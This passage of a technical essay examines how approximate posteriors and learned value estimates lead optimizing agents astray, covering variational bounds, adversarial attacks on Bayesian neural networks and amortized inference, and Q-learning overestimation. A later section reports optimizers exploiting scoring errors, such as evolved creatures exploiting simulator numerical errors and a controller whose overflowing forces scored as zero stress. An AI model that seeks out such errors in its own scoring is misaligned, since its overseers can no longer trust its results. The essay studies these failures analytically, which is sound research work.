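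If α is below 1, q can explore too little. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first of two actions is better, and q leaves out exactly the hypotheses under which it is. KL(q‖p) is then only 0.01, but the agent always takes the second action. If the rewards from that action carry no information about which of the two is better, the posterior probability stays at 1% and q stays just as close to the posterior. An agent that sampled from the exact posterior would try the first action about once in a hundred rounds and eventually discover whether it was better. The second action may well be the right choice in a single round, so the approximation can cause no regret in one search and still keep the agent from ever learning which action is better.

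If α is above 0, q can make the agent explore too much. It can keep a small, fixed probability on hypotheses that favor the worse action, even after their posterior probability has fallen close to zero. The agent then takes the worse action in a fixed share of rounds.

Forced exploration fixes the first problem when α is 0 or less. The agent sometimes picks an action at random, with a probability that shrinks slowly enough that the random picks never stop. For example, a probability of 1/t in round t gives only about 14 random picks in a million rounds. Under standard assumptions about the prior and the rewards, the average loss then falls to zero even if the limit on the divergence is large.

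This works because the random picks let the exact posterior concentrate on the truth, and a bounded KL(q‖p) then forces q to follow. Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove the second part for very general models. But q can follow very slowly. Their proof limits the probability that q gives to any region A to

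q(A) ≤ [KL(q‖p) + p(A)·e^δ]/δ for any δ > 0.

With a KL divergence of 2, q can assign about 18% probability to a region whose posterior probability is one in a million. This maximum drops below 1% only when the posterior probability is around 10⁻⁹⁰. A guarantee that holds in the limit of infinite data therefore provides little assurance about a search the agent runs with the data it has now.

*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* by Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) concludes that regret can grow only logarithmically if the error in an action's approximate posterior shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried. In the paper's counterexample, one action has an average reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. After n trials of the worse action, its approximate posterior puts probability n^(−α) on a reward of 2, where α sets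 how fast the error shrinks. Whenever the agent draws this value, it almost always takes the worse action, so total regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(1−α).

Even an error that shrinks as 1/n shrinks too slowly in this example. Here n counts only the rounds in which the agent took the worse action, so the error barely shrinks while the agent takes the better one. Over T rounds, the agent would take the worse action about √(2T) times, or about 1,400 times in a million rounds. If that count grew logarithmically, it would be in the tens.

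The same paper describes samplers that avoid the problem. They start from the previous round's sample and take a fixed number of small random steps guided by the slope of the posterior. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that these samplers keep regret logarithmic. The samplers never put much probability far from the true posterior, so the agent rarely draws a value that is far too optimistic. The proof requires posteriors with a single, well-shaped peak, so it doesn't cover posteriors with separate clusters, some of which variational inference tends to drop.

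### Fitting the approximation to the decision

An agent doesn't need an accurate posterior everywhere, only one that leads to good choices. In 2011, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed loss-calibrated inference, which takes the utilities into account while fitting q. If we add a constant to make all utilities positive, then for any q

ln V(a) ≥ E_q[ln U(a, θ)] − KL(q‖p).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It becomes an equality if q is proportional to the posterior times the action's utility. The program searches for the action and the q that together make the right-hand side as large as possible. (It again knows KL only up to ln Z, but this is the same for every action and doesn't affect the ranking.)

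The score never exceeds the true value, so no amount of search can find an overestimated action, provided the program computes the averages accurately. The regret is at most the amount by which the score underestimates the best action's value.

That amount can be large. Recall the risky action that gains 1 but loses a million under a hypothesis with probability 1 in 10,000, and the safe action that is always worth 0.9. Add a million to all utilities, and suppose the family allows q to cover only the ordinary hypotheses. After we undo the logarithm and subtract the million again, the scores are:

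| Action | Exact value | Score if q must leave out the bad hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −99.0 | −99.0 |
| Safe | 0.9 | −99.1 |

The risky action's score is exact, because the divergence term accounts for the missing probability. The same missing probability also lowers the safe action's score, although that action would do perfectly well under the bad hypothesis. The agent therefore takes the risky action and incurs a regret of 99.9, even though neither action's value is overestimated. With a family that could cover both kinds of hypotheses, the safe action would score 0.9 and the agent would choose it.

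*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) develops a theory of when an approximation is good enough for a particular decision. Plummer calls an approximation q ε-adequate if the best action under q has regret at most ε under the exact posterior. If several actions tie for best under q, only one of them has to meet this bound. An approximation can be very wrong about the unknowns and still be adequate.

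In one of his examples, a posterior over four unknowns has one pair with correlation 0.70 and another with 0.35. Each approximation keeps only some of these correlations. The agent makes two separate decisions. In one it estimates a number that depends on the first pair, and in the other a number that depends on the second. Its loss is the squared error of its estimate.

| Correlations kept | KL(q‖p) | Regret, first decision | Regret, second decision |
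|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Only 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first approximation is clearly the best by KL divergence, but for the second decision it does no better than ignoring both correlations. The approximation with more than eight times its divergence is perfect for that decision.

Plummer also defines a failure radius for an approximation q₀ that is already adequate. It is the smallest divergence KL(q‖q₀) at which some other distribution q leads to a regret above ε. Any q closer to q₀ than this radius still leads to an acceptable action. If the agent has to estimate a single number with squared-error loss, and q₀ is normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the radius is

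(√ε − |m₀ − m|)² / (2σ₀²),

where m is the exact posterior mean. With ε = 1, a mean that is off by 0.2 and σ₀ = 1, the radius is 0.32. If σ₀ were 0.5, it would be 1.28. A narrower approximation thus gets a larger margin of safety, which is awkward because variational inference tends to make q too narrow. The formula also requires the exact posterior mean, which the agent used an approximation to avoid computing. Plummer's theory treats such quantities as known and leaves their estimation to later work.

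### What happens when the agent gets more actions

An approximation that is adequate for one set of actions may not be adequate for a larger set. Suppose the village planner can only thin the wood or leave it alone. The approximation without the sacred grove gives thinning a value of 5.67 and leaving the wood alone a value of 2. The planner correctly thins the wood, so the approximation is adequate with ε = 0. If felling becomes possible, the same approximation gives it a value of 7.33, so the planner fells the wood and loses 2.9.

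The approximation omitted the hypothesis from the start, but neither of the first two actions did badly enough under that hypothesis to change the choice. A search over many actions is likely to include some that do. Plummer judges an approximation's adequacy for a specified task and notes that preserving several decisions at once requires stronger conditions. If an agent certifies its approximation on a short list of actions and then searches a much longer one, the certification does not extend to its choice from the longer list.

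Bounds based on the total error of q are more reliable, because they cover every action with utilities in a given range. But new actions can widen that range. Thinning and leaving have utilities between 0 and 10, so the planner can lose at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 by missing a hypothesis with probability 0.1. Their exact values differ by 2.7, so the planner is guaranteed to choose the better one. Felling has a utility of −40 if the grove is sacred, which widens the range to 50 and raises the limit to 5. The bound then no longer rules out the loss of 2.9.

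## Can search find adversarial actions against a learned approximation?

Variational inference has to fit a new q for each new set of observations. Amortized inference avoids this cost by training a neural network once, on simulated cases, to turn any observation into an approximate posterior. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, describe the standard procedure, neural posterior estimation:

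1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the prior.
2. Draw an observation x from the likelihood under θ, usually by running a simulator.
3. Repeat both steps until there are enough pairs, often 100,000 or more.
4. Adjust the network so that q(θ|x), the distribution it outputs for x, gives as much probability as possible to the θ that produced x. The training loss is the average of −ln q(θ|x) over all pairs.

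Up to a constant, this loss is the average of KL(p‖q) over observations drawn from the model. This direction of the divergence requires posterior draws, which the simulations already provide, since each simulated θ is an exact posterior draw for its own x. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network would output the exact posterior for every observation the model can produce.

An agent can save more time with a network that outputs action values directly. The program feeds it an observation and an action, and trains it to predict the utility U(a, θ) with the smallest squared error. The best possible prediction is V(a), and the expected loss splits into two parts:

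average of [V̂(a) − U(a, θ)]² = average of e(a)² + average posterior variance of U(a, θ).

Training can reduce only the first part, the squared inference error, and it does so on average over the training cases.

### Why a low training error says little about the chosen action

Suppose the average squared inference error after training is 0.0001 and the posterior variance of utility is 1. The loss is then 1.0001, so the inference error barely affects it. If all of the error falls on a kind of action that makes up one in a billion training cases, the average squared error on those actions is 0.0001 × 10⁹ = 100,000, and the network can overestimate their utility by about 316. A test on a million new cases from the same distribution has a 99.9% chance of including none of them. The loss doesn't limit the error on actions that never occur in training.

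A limit on the average error allows large errors in some cases, and a search can find those cases unless designers restrict how far the agent's choices may depart from the training distribution.

The danger also depends on what the network outputs. If it outputs a posterior q(θ|x) and the agent averages utilities over q, then q stays fixed while the agent searches over actions. The error in each action's expected utility is then at most R × TV for that observation, as in variational inference. If the network instead outputs action values, each action is a new input on which the network can make a mistake.

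### How an action resembles an image

Researchers have studied this kind of search since about 2014, mostly on networks that classify images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer, even though the right answer hasn't changed.

The closest match to an agent's search comes from Bayesian neural networks. Here each hypothesis is a complete set of network weights w. The program approximates the posterior over weights given the training data D, then averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. The probability that image x belongs to class y has the same form as an action's exact value:

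p(y | x, D) = E[p(y | x, w) | D]

V(a) = E[U(a, θ) | D]

The image corresponds to the action, the weights to the hypothesis, and the class probability to the utility. So searching for the image with the highest average probability of "cat" is the same kind of computation as searching for the action with the highest V̂.

A successful attack on a Bayesian network is not by itself evidence of inference error. Experimenters compare the network's answer with the true label, but inference error is the difference between the network's answer and the exact posterior. If the exact posterior would also give the label "cat" to a picture of a dog, the mistake comes from the prior or likelihood.

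### Gal and Smith's conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that some Bayesian neural networks would be immune to adversarial inputs. They count an input as adversarial if it is a "garbage" image, which is far from the training data but confidently classified, or a changed image that moves the network from one confident answer to another.

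In their proof, they measure how much the posterior's networks disagree as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If half the networks are certain of class 1 and half are certain of class 0, the average prediction is 0.5 and the disagreement is as high as possible. If every network outputs 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

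Call a two-class prediction confident if its probability is below ε or above 1 − ε, with ε = 0.1 for example. The two conditions are:

- Every network in the posterior classifies all training images with certainty and correctly. It also respects every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways, so in effect it has seen all the transformed images too.
- Disagreement rises quickly away from these images. Around each one is a small region where the average prediction stays confident, and outside all such regions the disagreement exceeds the entropy of a prediction with probability ε.

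In this argument, the average prediction is continuous and equals exactly 0 or 1 at each training image, so it stays confident and keeps the same class in some region around that image. Outside these regions, the entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the disagreement, so the prediction must lie between ε and 1 − ε. Every input therefore gets either the label of a nearby training image or an uncertain prediction, and neither counts as adversarial.

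The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it rules out confident answers far from the data by definition. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove such a network exists. The result also applies only partly to actions. Disagreement pulls a class probability towards the middle, but an unfamiliar action that might gain 1,000 or lose 10 with equal probability still has an expected utility of 495.

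To test real networks, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but relatively exact Markov chain method that uses the slope of the posterior to take long steps. They let a strong attack change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ordinary network, the attack changed the label of 97% of images, while random noise of the same size changed 3%. For the HMC network, the attack changed 32% and noise changed 23%, so the attack did little better than noise.

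Gal and Smith then compared HMC with dropout, an approximation that takes little compute. It switches off random parts of one network and treats the resulting variants as posterior draws. A map of the disagreement showed "holes" for dropout, places far from the training data where the variants agreed but the HMC networks did not. Gal and Smith searched for these holes by laying a grid over a two-dimensional map of possible images, measuring the network's uncertainty at each point, and picking the low-uncertainty points farthest from the data. The network assigned a class probability above 0.9 to about three quarters of the images they found.

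This experiment resembles a search over actions more than most attacks do, because the search could go anywhere on the map. But the success rate was measured on only 15 images. Combining four dropout networks filled some of the holes, reducing the strong attack's success rate from 91% to 79% of images at one perturbation size and from 37% to 26% at a smaller one.

### "Attacking Bayes"

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, challenged the belief that Bayesian neural networks are naturally robust. They trained a small four-layer network and the larger ResNet-18 on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (FashionMNIST), and also trained ResNet-18 on images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They compared HMC, dropout, variational inference over the network's weights, and variational inference over the functions it computes. HMC was feasible only for the small network,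 which has about 100,000 weights.

The attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a damaging change to the input, in either one step or 40. At each step, they use the average prediction of ten networks drawn from the posterior. Another attack takes 40 steps to make the answer wrong, then 40 more to reduce the network's uncertainty about it. For digits, no pixel may change by more than 0.3. The table shows the results for the small network on digits, where random guessing would get 10% right.

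| Inference method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 40 steps | Detection score, two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 60 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 18 |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 20 |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 27 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | – |

The last column shows whether refusing to answer when uncertain could protect a network. Half of the test images were originals and half were attacked, and the score averages accuracy over many refusal thresholds. A perfect detector would score 87.5, random refusal 50, and a detector that always refuses the original images first 12.5. HMC scored 60 on digits, slightly better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On clothes, HMC scored 41 and the approximations scored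 24 to 29.

Another test is closer to the situation of an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions. The networks had to detect images of a kind they had never seen, such as clothes after training on digits. Small changes to these unfamiliar images made the networks more certain about them than about real digits. The detection score fell to 47 for HMC and to between 15 and 20 for the approximations.

Why had others found Bayesian networks so robust? Feng and colleagues checked the code behind four earlier papers and traced the apparent robustness to weak or faulty attacks:

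- All four papers' code applied softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, twice. This distorted the slopes that the attacks follow.
- Carbone and colleagues in 2020, and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2022, averaged the slopes of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the slope of the loss of the average prediction. Very large raw outputs also caused numerical errors that set many slopes to zero. After corrections, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 97% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.
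- Zhang and colleagues in 2021 computed the slope for one randomly drawn network and used unusual attack settings. At one perturbation size, accuracy fell from 11.4% to 4.2% after correction.
- A different 2018 paper by Smith and Gal, on detecting attacks on pictures of cats and dogs, cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly and let information leak between test images. Without these errors, detection was no better than chance.

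Averaging the networks' separate losses weakens an attack because a few networks with very high loss can dominate the average. Suppose three networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and one in a billion. Their average loss is high, about 7, even though their average prediction still favors the correct class with a probability of 0.6.

This also casts some doubt on Gal and Smith's result for HMC, since their attack drew a new network each time it computed a slope. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, used a test that is weak for a different reason. Their robustness claim is about attacks built against an ordinary network, and a search for one network's errors may not find another's.

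### Is the approximation to blame?

If the prior, likelihood and inference were all exactly right, the network's probabilities would be correct on average even for attacked images, because the attacker picks the image using only information already available to the network. The exact agent is not disappointed on average for the same reason. (The attacks may also use the original image's true label, but the network's own answer would work almost as well, since it is right 99% of the time.) With ten classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least 10%, so expected accuracy would also be at least 10%, whereas HMC's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

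The error could come from the prior or from the inference. A standard prior over weights may give too much probability to networks whose answers change when someone alters a few pixels. Exact inference would then give bad answers too, and the failure would lie outside the question of what approximation alone can do. Alternatively, HMC may be inaccurate, because a chain of limited length can miss parts of the posterior.

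The detection scores suggest that approximation makes at least part of the problem worse. On the same architecture and digits, HMC scored 60 and the approximations scored 18 to 27. If the priors were comparable, this gap comes from inference, even though accuracy collapsed for every method.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) made a more controlled comparison in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained the same architectures with HMC, variational inference and dropout, and matched the priors for HMC and variational inference. They then drew networks from each approximate posterior and checked whether an attack or a formal search could change each network's answer. They estimated robustness as the share of networks whose answers did not change.

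For a given digit, the dropout networks tended to all resist an attack or all fail, while the HMC networks varied more. HMC was more robust against strong attacks on digits and in all the tests on traffic signs, though its accuracy was sometimes lower. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout understates uncertainty and that the normal distributions used in variational inference may be inadequate under attack.

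Their measure lets the attacker choose a different image for each network, whereas an agent has to choose one action that looks good on average over all hypotheses. Each network might be fooled by a different image even if no single image fools the average. The HMC network for digits also reached only about 87% accuracy on unaltered images, so it is a doubtful stand-in for exact inference.

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, compare a large set of sampled networks with a single network trained to reproduce their average prediction, which is a form of amortization. The sampled set looked very robust, while the single network was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one. They conclude that the single network fails to reproduce the average away from the training data. But they attacked the set using the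 average of its networks' gradients, which made that attack weaker than the one on the single network.

Better comparisons could separate the causes:

- Take the images that fool an approximation and evaluate them with a long HMC run under the same prior. If HMC gives the right answer, the approximation is at fault. The gap between the two average predictions estimates e(â) directly.
- Run HMC for longer and from several starting points, then repeat the attack. If robustness keeps improving, the earlier failure was at least partly computational.
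- Draw a "true" network from the prior and let it label both the training and the test images. The model is then correct by construction, so systematic overconfidence on attacked images must come from the inference.
- Keep the inference method fixed and change the prior or architecture, to see how much of the failure depends on the model.

### Attacks on amortized posteriors

Neural posterior estimation makes the third comparison easier, because its training and test data normally come from the model itself. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of several problems. For 10,000 new observations, they then searched for a small change δ that would move the network's posterior as far as possible, by maximizing

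KL( q(θ|x) ‖ q(θ|x + δ) ), with the size of δ limited.

Even under exact inference, the posterior should shift somewhat when the observation changes. But the adversarial changes were barely visible, and except in a simple linear problem, they moved the network's posterior several orders of magnitude further than random changes of the same size. The stronger attacks produced posteriors concentrated on wrong hypotheses. In a model of a nerve cell, the original recording had one voltage spike, but hypotheses drawn from the posterior after the attack produced two.

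Gloeckler and colleagues give several reasons to attribute the failures to the network. Data simulated from the attacked posterior matched neither the original observation nor the changed one. Different networks for the same problem had different weaknesses, even though they were all approximating the same posterior. For some problems, the researchers also ran a Markov chain on the changed observations and confirmed that the network's posterior was a poor approximation. In an epidemic problem, the attack seems to have produced data that the simulator could not generate, so a wrong model may explain part of that failure.

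This is the clearest evidence here that a search can find large inference errors, as opposed to errors in a model. But the search changed the observation, and an agent usually can't change an observation it has already made. If the network only outputs q(θ|x), searching over actions doesn't change q. An agent would be more exposed to these errors if its network takes the action as an input, or if it plans several steps ahead and judges each plan by the network's outputs for the observations that plan might lead to. In the second case, searching over plans also searches over x, and can favor plans likely to lead to observations for which q is inaccurate.

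### Small changes and free search

Most of these experiments allow only small changes to the input, so that the true answer stays the same. Any large change in the output must then be mostly error. An agent's search has no such limit, so it can reach stranger inputs on which the network may be further off. But it can also reach actions that are truly better, so an unrestricted search doesn't necessarily lead to a worse outcome than a restricted one.

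Small changes can hurt an agent too. Suppose a tiny adjustment to an action barely affects its exact value but raises its estimate to the top of the scale. If the agent adjusts the best action this way, it will get less than the estimate but lose almost nothing. But if most bad actions can also be adjusted this way, the highest estimates no longer separate good actions from bad ones. The results on images make this plausible, since the 40-step attack worked on almost every image. However, the attack only had to change the label to some other class, which is easier than giving a bad input a top estimate.

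### Defences

Gloeckler and colleagues' defence makes the network respond more smoothly to its input. For a small change δ, the divergence that their attack maximises is approximately ½ δᵀIδ, where the Fisher information matrix I measures how fast the network's posterior changes with each part of x. They penalise the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries in the training loss. This made attacks much less effective and only slightly reduced accuracy on unchanged data, but training took about four times as long and the posteriors became too wide. Combining several networks hardly helped, unlike in Gal and Smith's work with dropout.

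A designer could penalize the slope of V̂ with respect to the action in the same way. If the error changes by at most L for each unit of distance, an action at distance d from a well-estimated one has at most Ld more error. This limits the error near the training actions but allows very large errors far from them. The penalty is also an average over training cases, so it doesn't guarantee any particular L.

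*Attacking Bayes* is more sceptical about defences for Bayesian neural networks. It reviews the field and finds that only adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked examples, has withstood attacks of standard strength. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) builds robustness into the likelihood and can prove that some predictions do not change under small perturbations. But this changes the model as well as the inference, because a new likelihood defines a new posterior.

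These results are old, and the HMC experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards. Later work on amortized inference includes *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) and the method of Khoo and colleagues, which deals with data containing some arbitrary outliers. In that case the model is wrong about the data, but nobody has searched for the network's weak points.

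Khoo and colleagues change the trained network's input without retraining the network. This input is normally a short summary of the data, such as a few averages. Their program searches for the summary whose typical data best match the actual observations, using a distance measure that limits the influence of outliers. It substitutes this summary for the original only when the observations look unlike anything the simulator would produce. The network then gets an input closer to those it was trained on.

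The same trick would not work directly for an action network. If a program replaced a strange action with a similar but more familiar one, the network would estimate the value of the familiar action. That estimate would apply to the agent's behavior only if the agent took the familiar action too.

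## Has optimization been seen to exploit errors of computation?

In the experiments on neural networks, researchers were trying to make a network fail, whereas an agent only looks for high scores. In several documented cases, an ordinary search for a high score ended at an error in how the program computed the score, although the score itself was well defined. Most of these cases come from simulated evolution and reinforcement learning, and a few from decisions based on approximate posteriors.

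### Simulated creatures and numerical errors

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs, makes altered copies of the best ones, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers surprised by their results. Some involve physics simulators that used the intended laws of motion but computed the motion inaccurately.

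Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on how well they swam. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The method worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up in fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

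A weight on a spring shows how this can happen. In the simplest version of Euler's method, each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is how fast the weight oscillates. The energy should stay constant. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains about 10% in energy over 1,000 steps. If it oscillates ten times faster, its energy grows about 21,000-fold over the same number of steps. Someone who tested the simulator only on slow oscillations would think it was accurate.

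Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search shrank the robots to a few cells, which made the time steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, making the robot vibrate quickly across the ground. Because the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot's design, the search could raise the score by making the simulation less accurate. An agent that uses less computing time to evaluate plans that look simple would be vulnerable in the same way.

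In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Almost immediately, the search found controllers with nearly perfect scores. These controllers produced forces too large for the program to store, and the stored values sometimes rolled over to zero. The program scored zero force as no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so some of the worst controllers got the best scores.

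None of these programs had a posterior, but an agent that has one may need a simulator to compute U(a, θ), the utility of action a under hypothesis θ. An error in the simulator then carries over to V̂(a), even if every hypothesis has the right probability. Drawing fresh hypotheses would not remove the error, because the same simulator would compute their utilities.

These accounts don't measure how much of each score was false. The researchers found the errors by watching the designs move or by tracing suspiciously good scores. Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often optimization exploits such errors. Some of the other anecdotes don't involve errors of computation. In one, an error in the physicists' energy model let a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point.

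### Overestimation in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning provides actual measurements. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. After the program takes the action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

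r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

As in the optimizer's curse, taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Each update then carries this overestimation into the estimate for the preceding state.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Suppose n actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. One update then overestimates by γc on average, where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the average overestimate is about 0.06.

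The excess can grow over repeated updates. If every state has the same average excess b, then b = γ(b + c), so b = γc/(1 − γ). In the example, b is 1.27, almost 13 times the largest error in any single estimate. An error bound for one step of a computation may therefore be far too low for the final result.

Thrun and Schwartz also worked out how small ε must be for Q-learning to find the best path to a goal when the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Under their pessimistic assumptions, they expect learning to fail if ε is above the limit in the table.

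| Steps to the goal | 2 actions per step | 5 actions per step | Unlimited actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0056 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.00055 | 0.00036 |

More actions tighten the limit by at most a factor of three, because these errors are bounded. Longer paths matter much more, because at the start of a long path, one step towards the goal barely changes the value of the state, and even a small error can make the wrong action look best. If the goal is 60 steps away, one step changes the value by at most about 0.006, whatever the discount factor.

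In their experiment, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Even with the approximation method that worked best, the robot failed completely to learn when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one kind of neural network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no correct value could exceed 1.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) provides the clearest measurement, using a game of roulette. A player can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away with $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and brings the player back to the same table. Such a bet is therefore worth −$0.053, since the player can walk away afterwards. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that gave more weight to recent results reduced this to about $9.60.

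A player who trusted these values would never leave. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, betting forever costs 0.053/(1 − 0.95), or about $1.06, which is about a twentieth of the overestimation. The overestimation did harm because it applied to the bets but not to walking away. It would have been harmless if the player had to place a bet, since all the bets were overvalued by almost the same amount.

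### Separate estimates for choosing and evaluating

Van Hasselt's remedy uses two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from separate experiences. To update A, the program picks the action with the highest value in A but uses that action's value in B. It reverses the roles when it updates B. If an action looks good in A by luck, there is no particular reason for it to look good in B.

This works like checking a chosen action on fresh samples. If B is unbiased and independent of A, its estimate of the chosen action averages V(â). On average, this estimate is below the best action's value, V(a*), by exactly the expected regret. Double Q-learning can therefore underestimate values, although van Hasselt saw no significant underestimation in roulette, where it approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

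The same problem appeared in DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network to play Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found substantial overestimation in some games and showed that errors from any source can cause it. The games were deterministic, so random rewards like those in roulette can't explain it. The paper introduced Double DQN, which chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy. Double DQN played better overall.

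Double DQN evaluates a network's choices with an older copy of that network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN because the copy shares many of the network's errors. They instead train two value functions and use each to evaluate the other's choices. Their program overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher in 47 of 57 games. The two functions share some layers, so they are not fully independent. The researchers also changed how often the program reuses old experience and updates the copies, so the better scores may not be due to the second function alone.

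These programs learn from samples instead of computing expectations from a known posterior. The roulette example comes close to sampling from a correct model, because the simulated wheel has exactly the intended odds. In Atari, it is harder to separate errors due to limited experience from errors due to the network.

### Policies chosen with approximate posteriors

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an expert values from the expert's behavior. The Bayesian version produces a posterior over possible rewards.

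The researchers generated 100 random worlds, each a grid of 64 squares with unknown rewards. In each world, the agent saw five short demonstrations by an expert who usually took good actions. The study compared two variational approximations, the older AVRIL and the new QVIRL, with a reference posterior made up of 5,000 draws from a Markov chain. With five actions per square, each world had more than 10³⁰ policies, and the agent chose the one with the highest expected reward under each posterior.

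The study scored every chosen policy under the reference posterior and under the true rewards. On its scale, a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100 under the true rewards.

| Posterior used to choose the policy | Value under reference posterior | Value under true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain (reference) | 112.1 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 106.4 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 5.4 | −22.2 |
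| None (random policy) | 5.4 | 0 |

If we treat the reference as exact, the middle column gives a regret of 5.7 for QVIRL and 106.7 for AVRIL (the standard errors of the values are about 3). Full optimization over a huge set of policies did little damage with QVIRL, but it removed all the benefit of choosing a policy with AVRIL.

AVRIL was far too confident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. In a smaller test world, its standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five of nine squares, where the correct value was between 40 and 64. A common check, comparing each method's predictions of the expert's actions with those of the reference, would have missed most of the difference between the methods. The total variation distance from the reference was 0.21 for QVIRL and 0.25 for AVRIL.

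The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate inference error. The agent that used the reference posterior expected 112.1 and got 75.4, although an agent with a correct model and exact inference gets what it expects on average. One likely reason is a small mismatch between the prior and the worlds. Reaching any of the 10% of squares with the highest rewards ended the episode, but the prior did not account for this. The agent could therefore give some probability to collecting a very high reward repeatedly on a square where the true reward was never that high. The scale may also contribute, because it divides scores by what the best policy earns under the true rewards, and the guarantee that expected and actual rewards match on average doesn't cover scores adjusted this way.

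The comparison also omits the values that QVIRL and AVRIL predicted for their policies, so it shows regret but not whether the methods overestimated those values. It tests only full optimization, not weaker search.

### Bandits, Bayesian optimization and planning

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) is the best-known comparison of approximate posteriors in repeated choice. It tested many approximations in Thompson sampling. Many methods that had done well at ordinary prediction did worse when the agent had to choose its own data. But nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so we can't tell whether low rewards came from the approximation or from the model.

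van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, give a reason to suspect the model. They studied Q-learning with an approximate posterior over network weights and made this posterior artificially narrow by raising it to a power 1/T, with T below 1. If the model and the inference were right, T = 1 should work best. Instead, lower values of T led to better play, even in the game for which the researchers had tuned the program at T = 1. They found that the usual normal distributions fit neither the weights of trained networks nor the prediction errors, and that better priors improved performance. This doesn't prove that the inference was accurate.

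Bayesian optimization has a problem that is easier to trace to the approximation. The method looks for the best setting of, say, a machine by modeling the payoff as a Gaussian process and trying settings where the payoff might be high. One old approximation represents the payoff as a weighted sum of bumps around a few chosen settings. Far from every bump, the sum is close to zero whatever the weights are, so the approximate posterior has almost no uncertainty about the payoff where the true posterior has the most.

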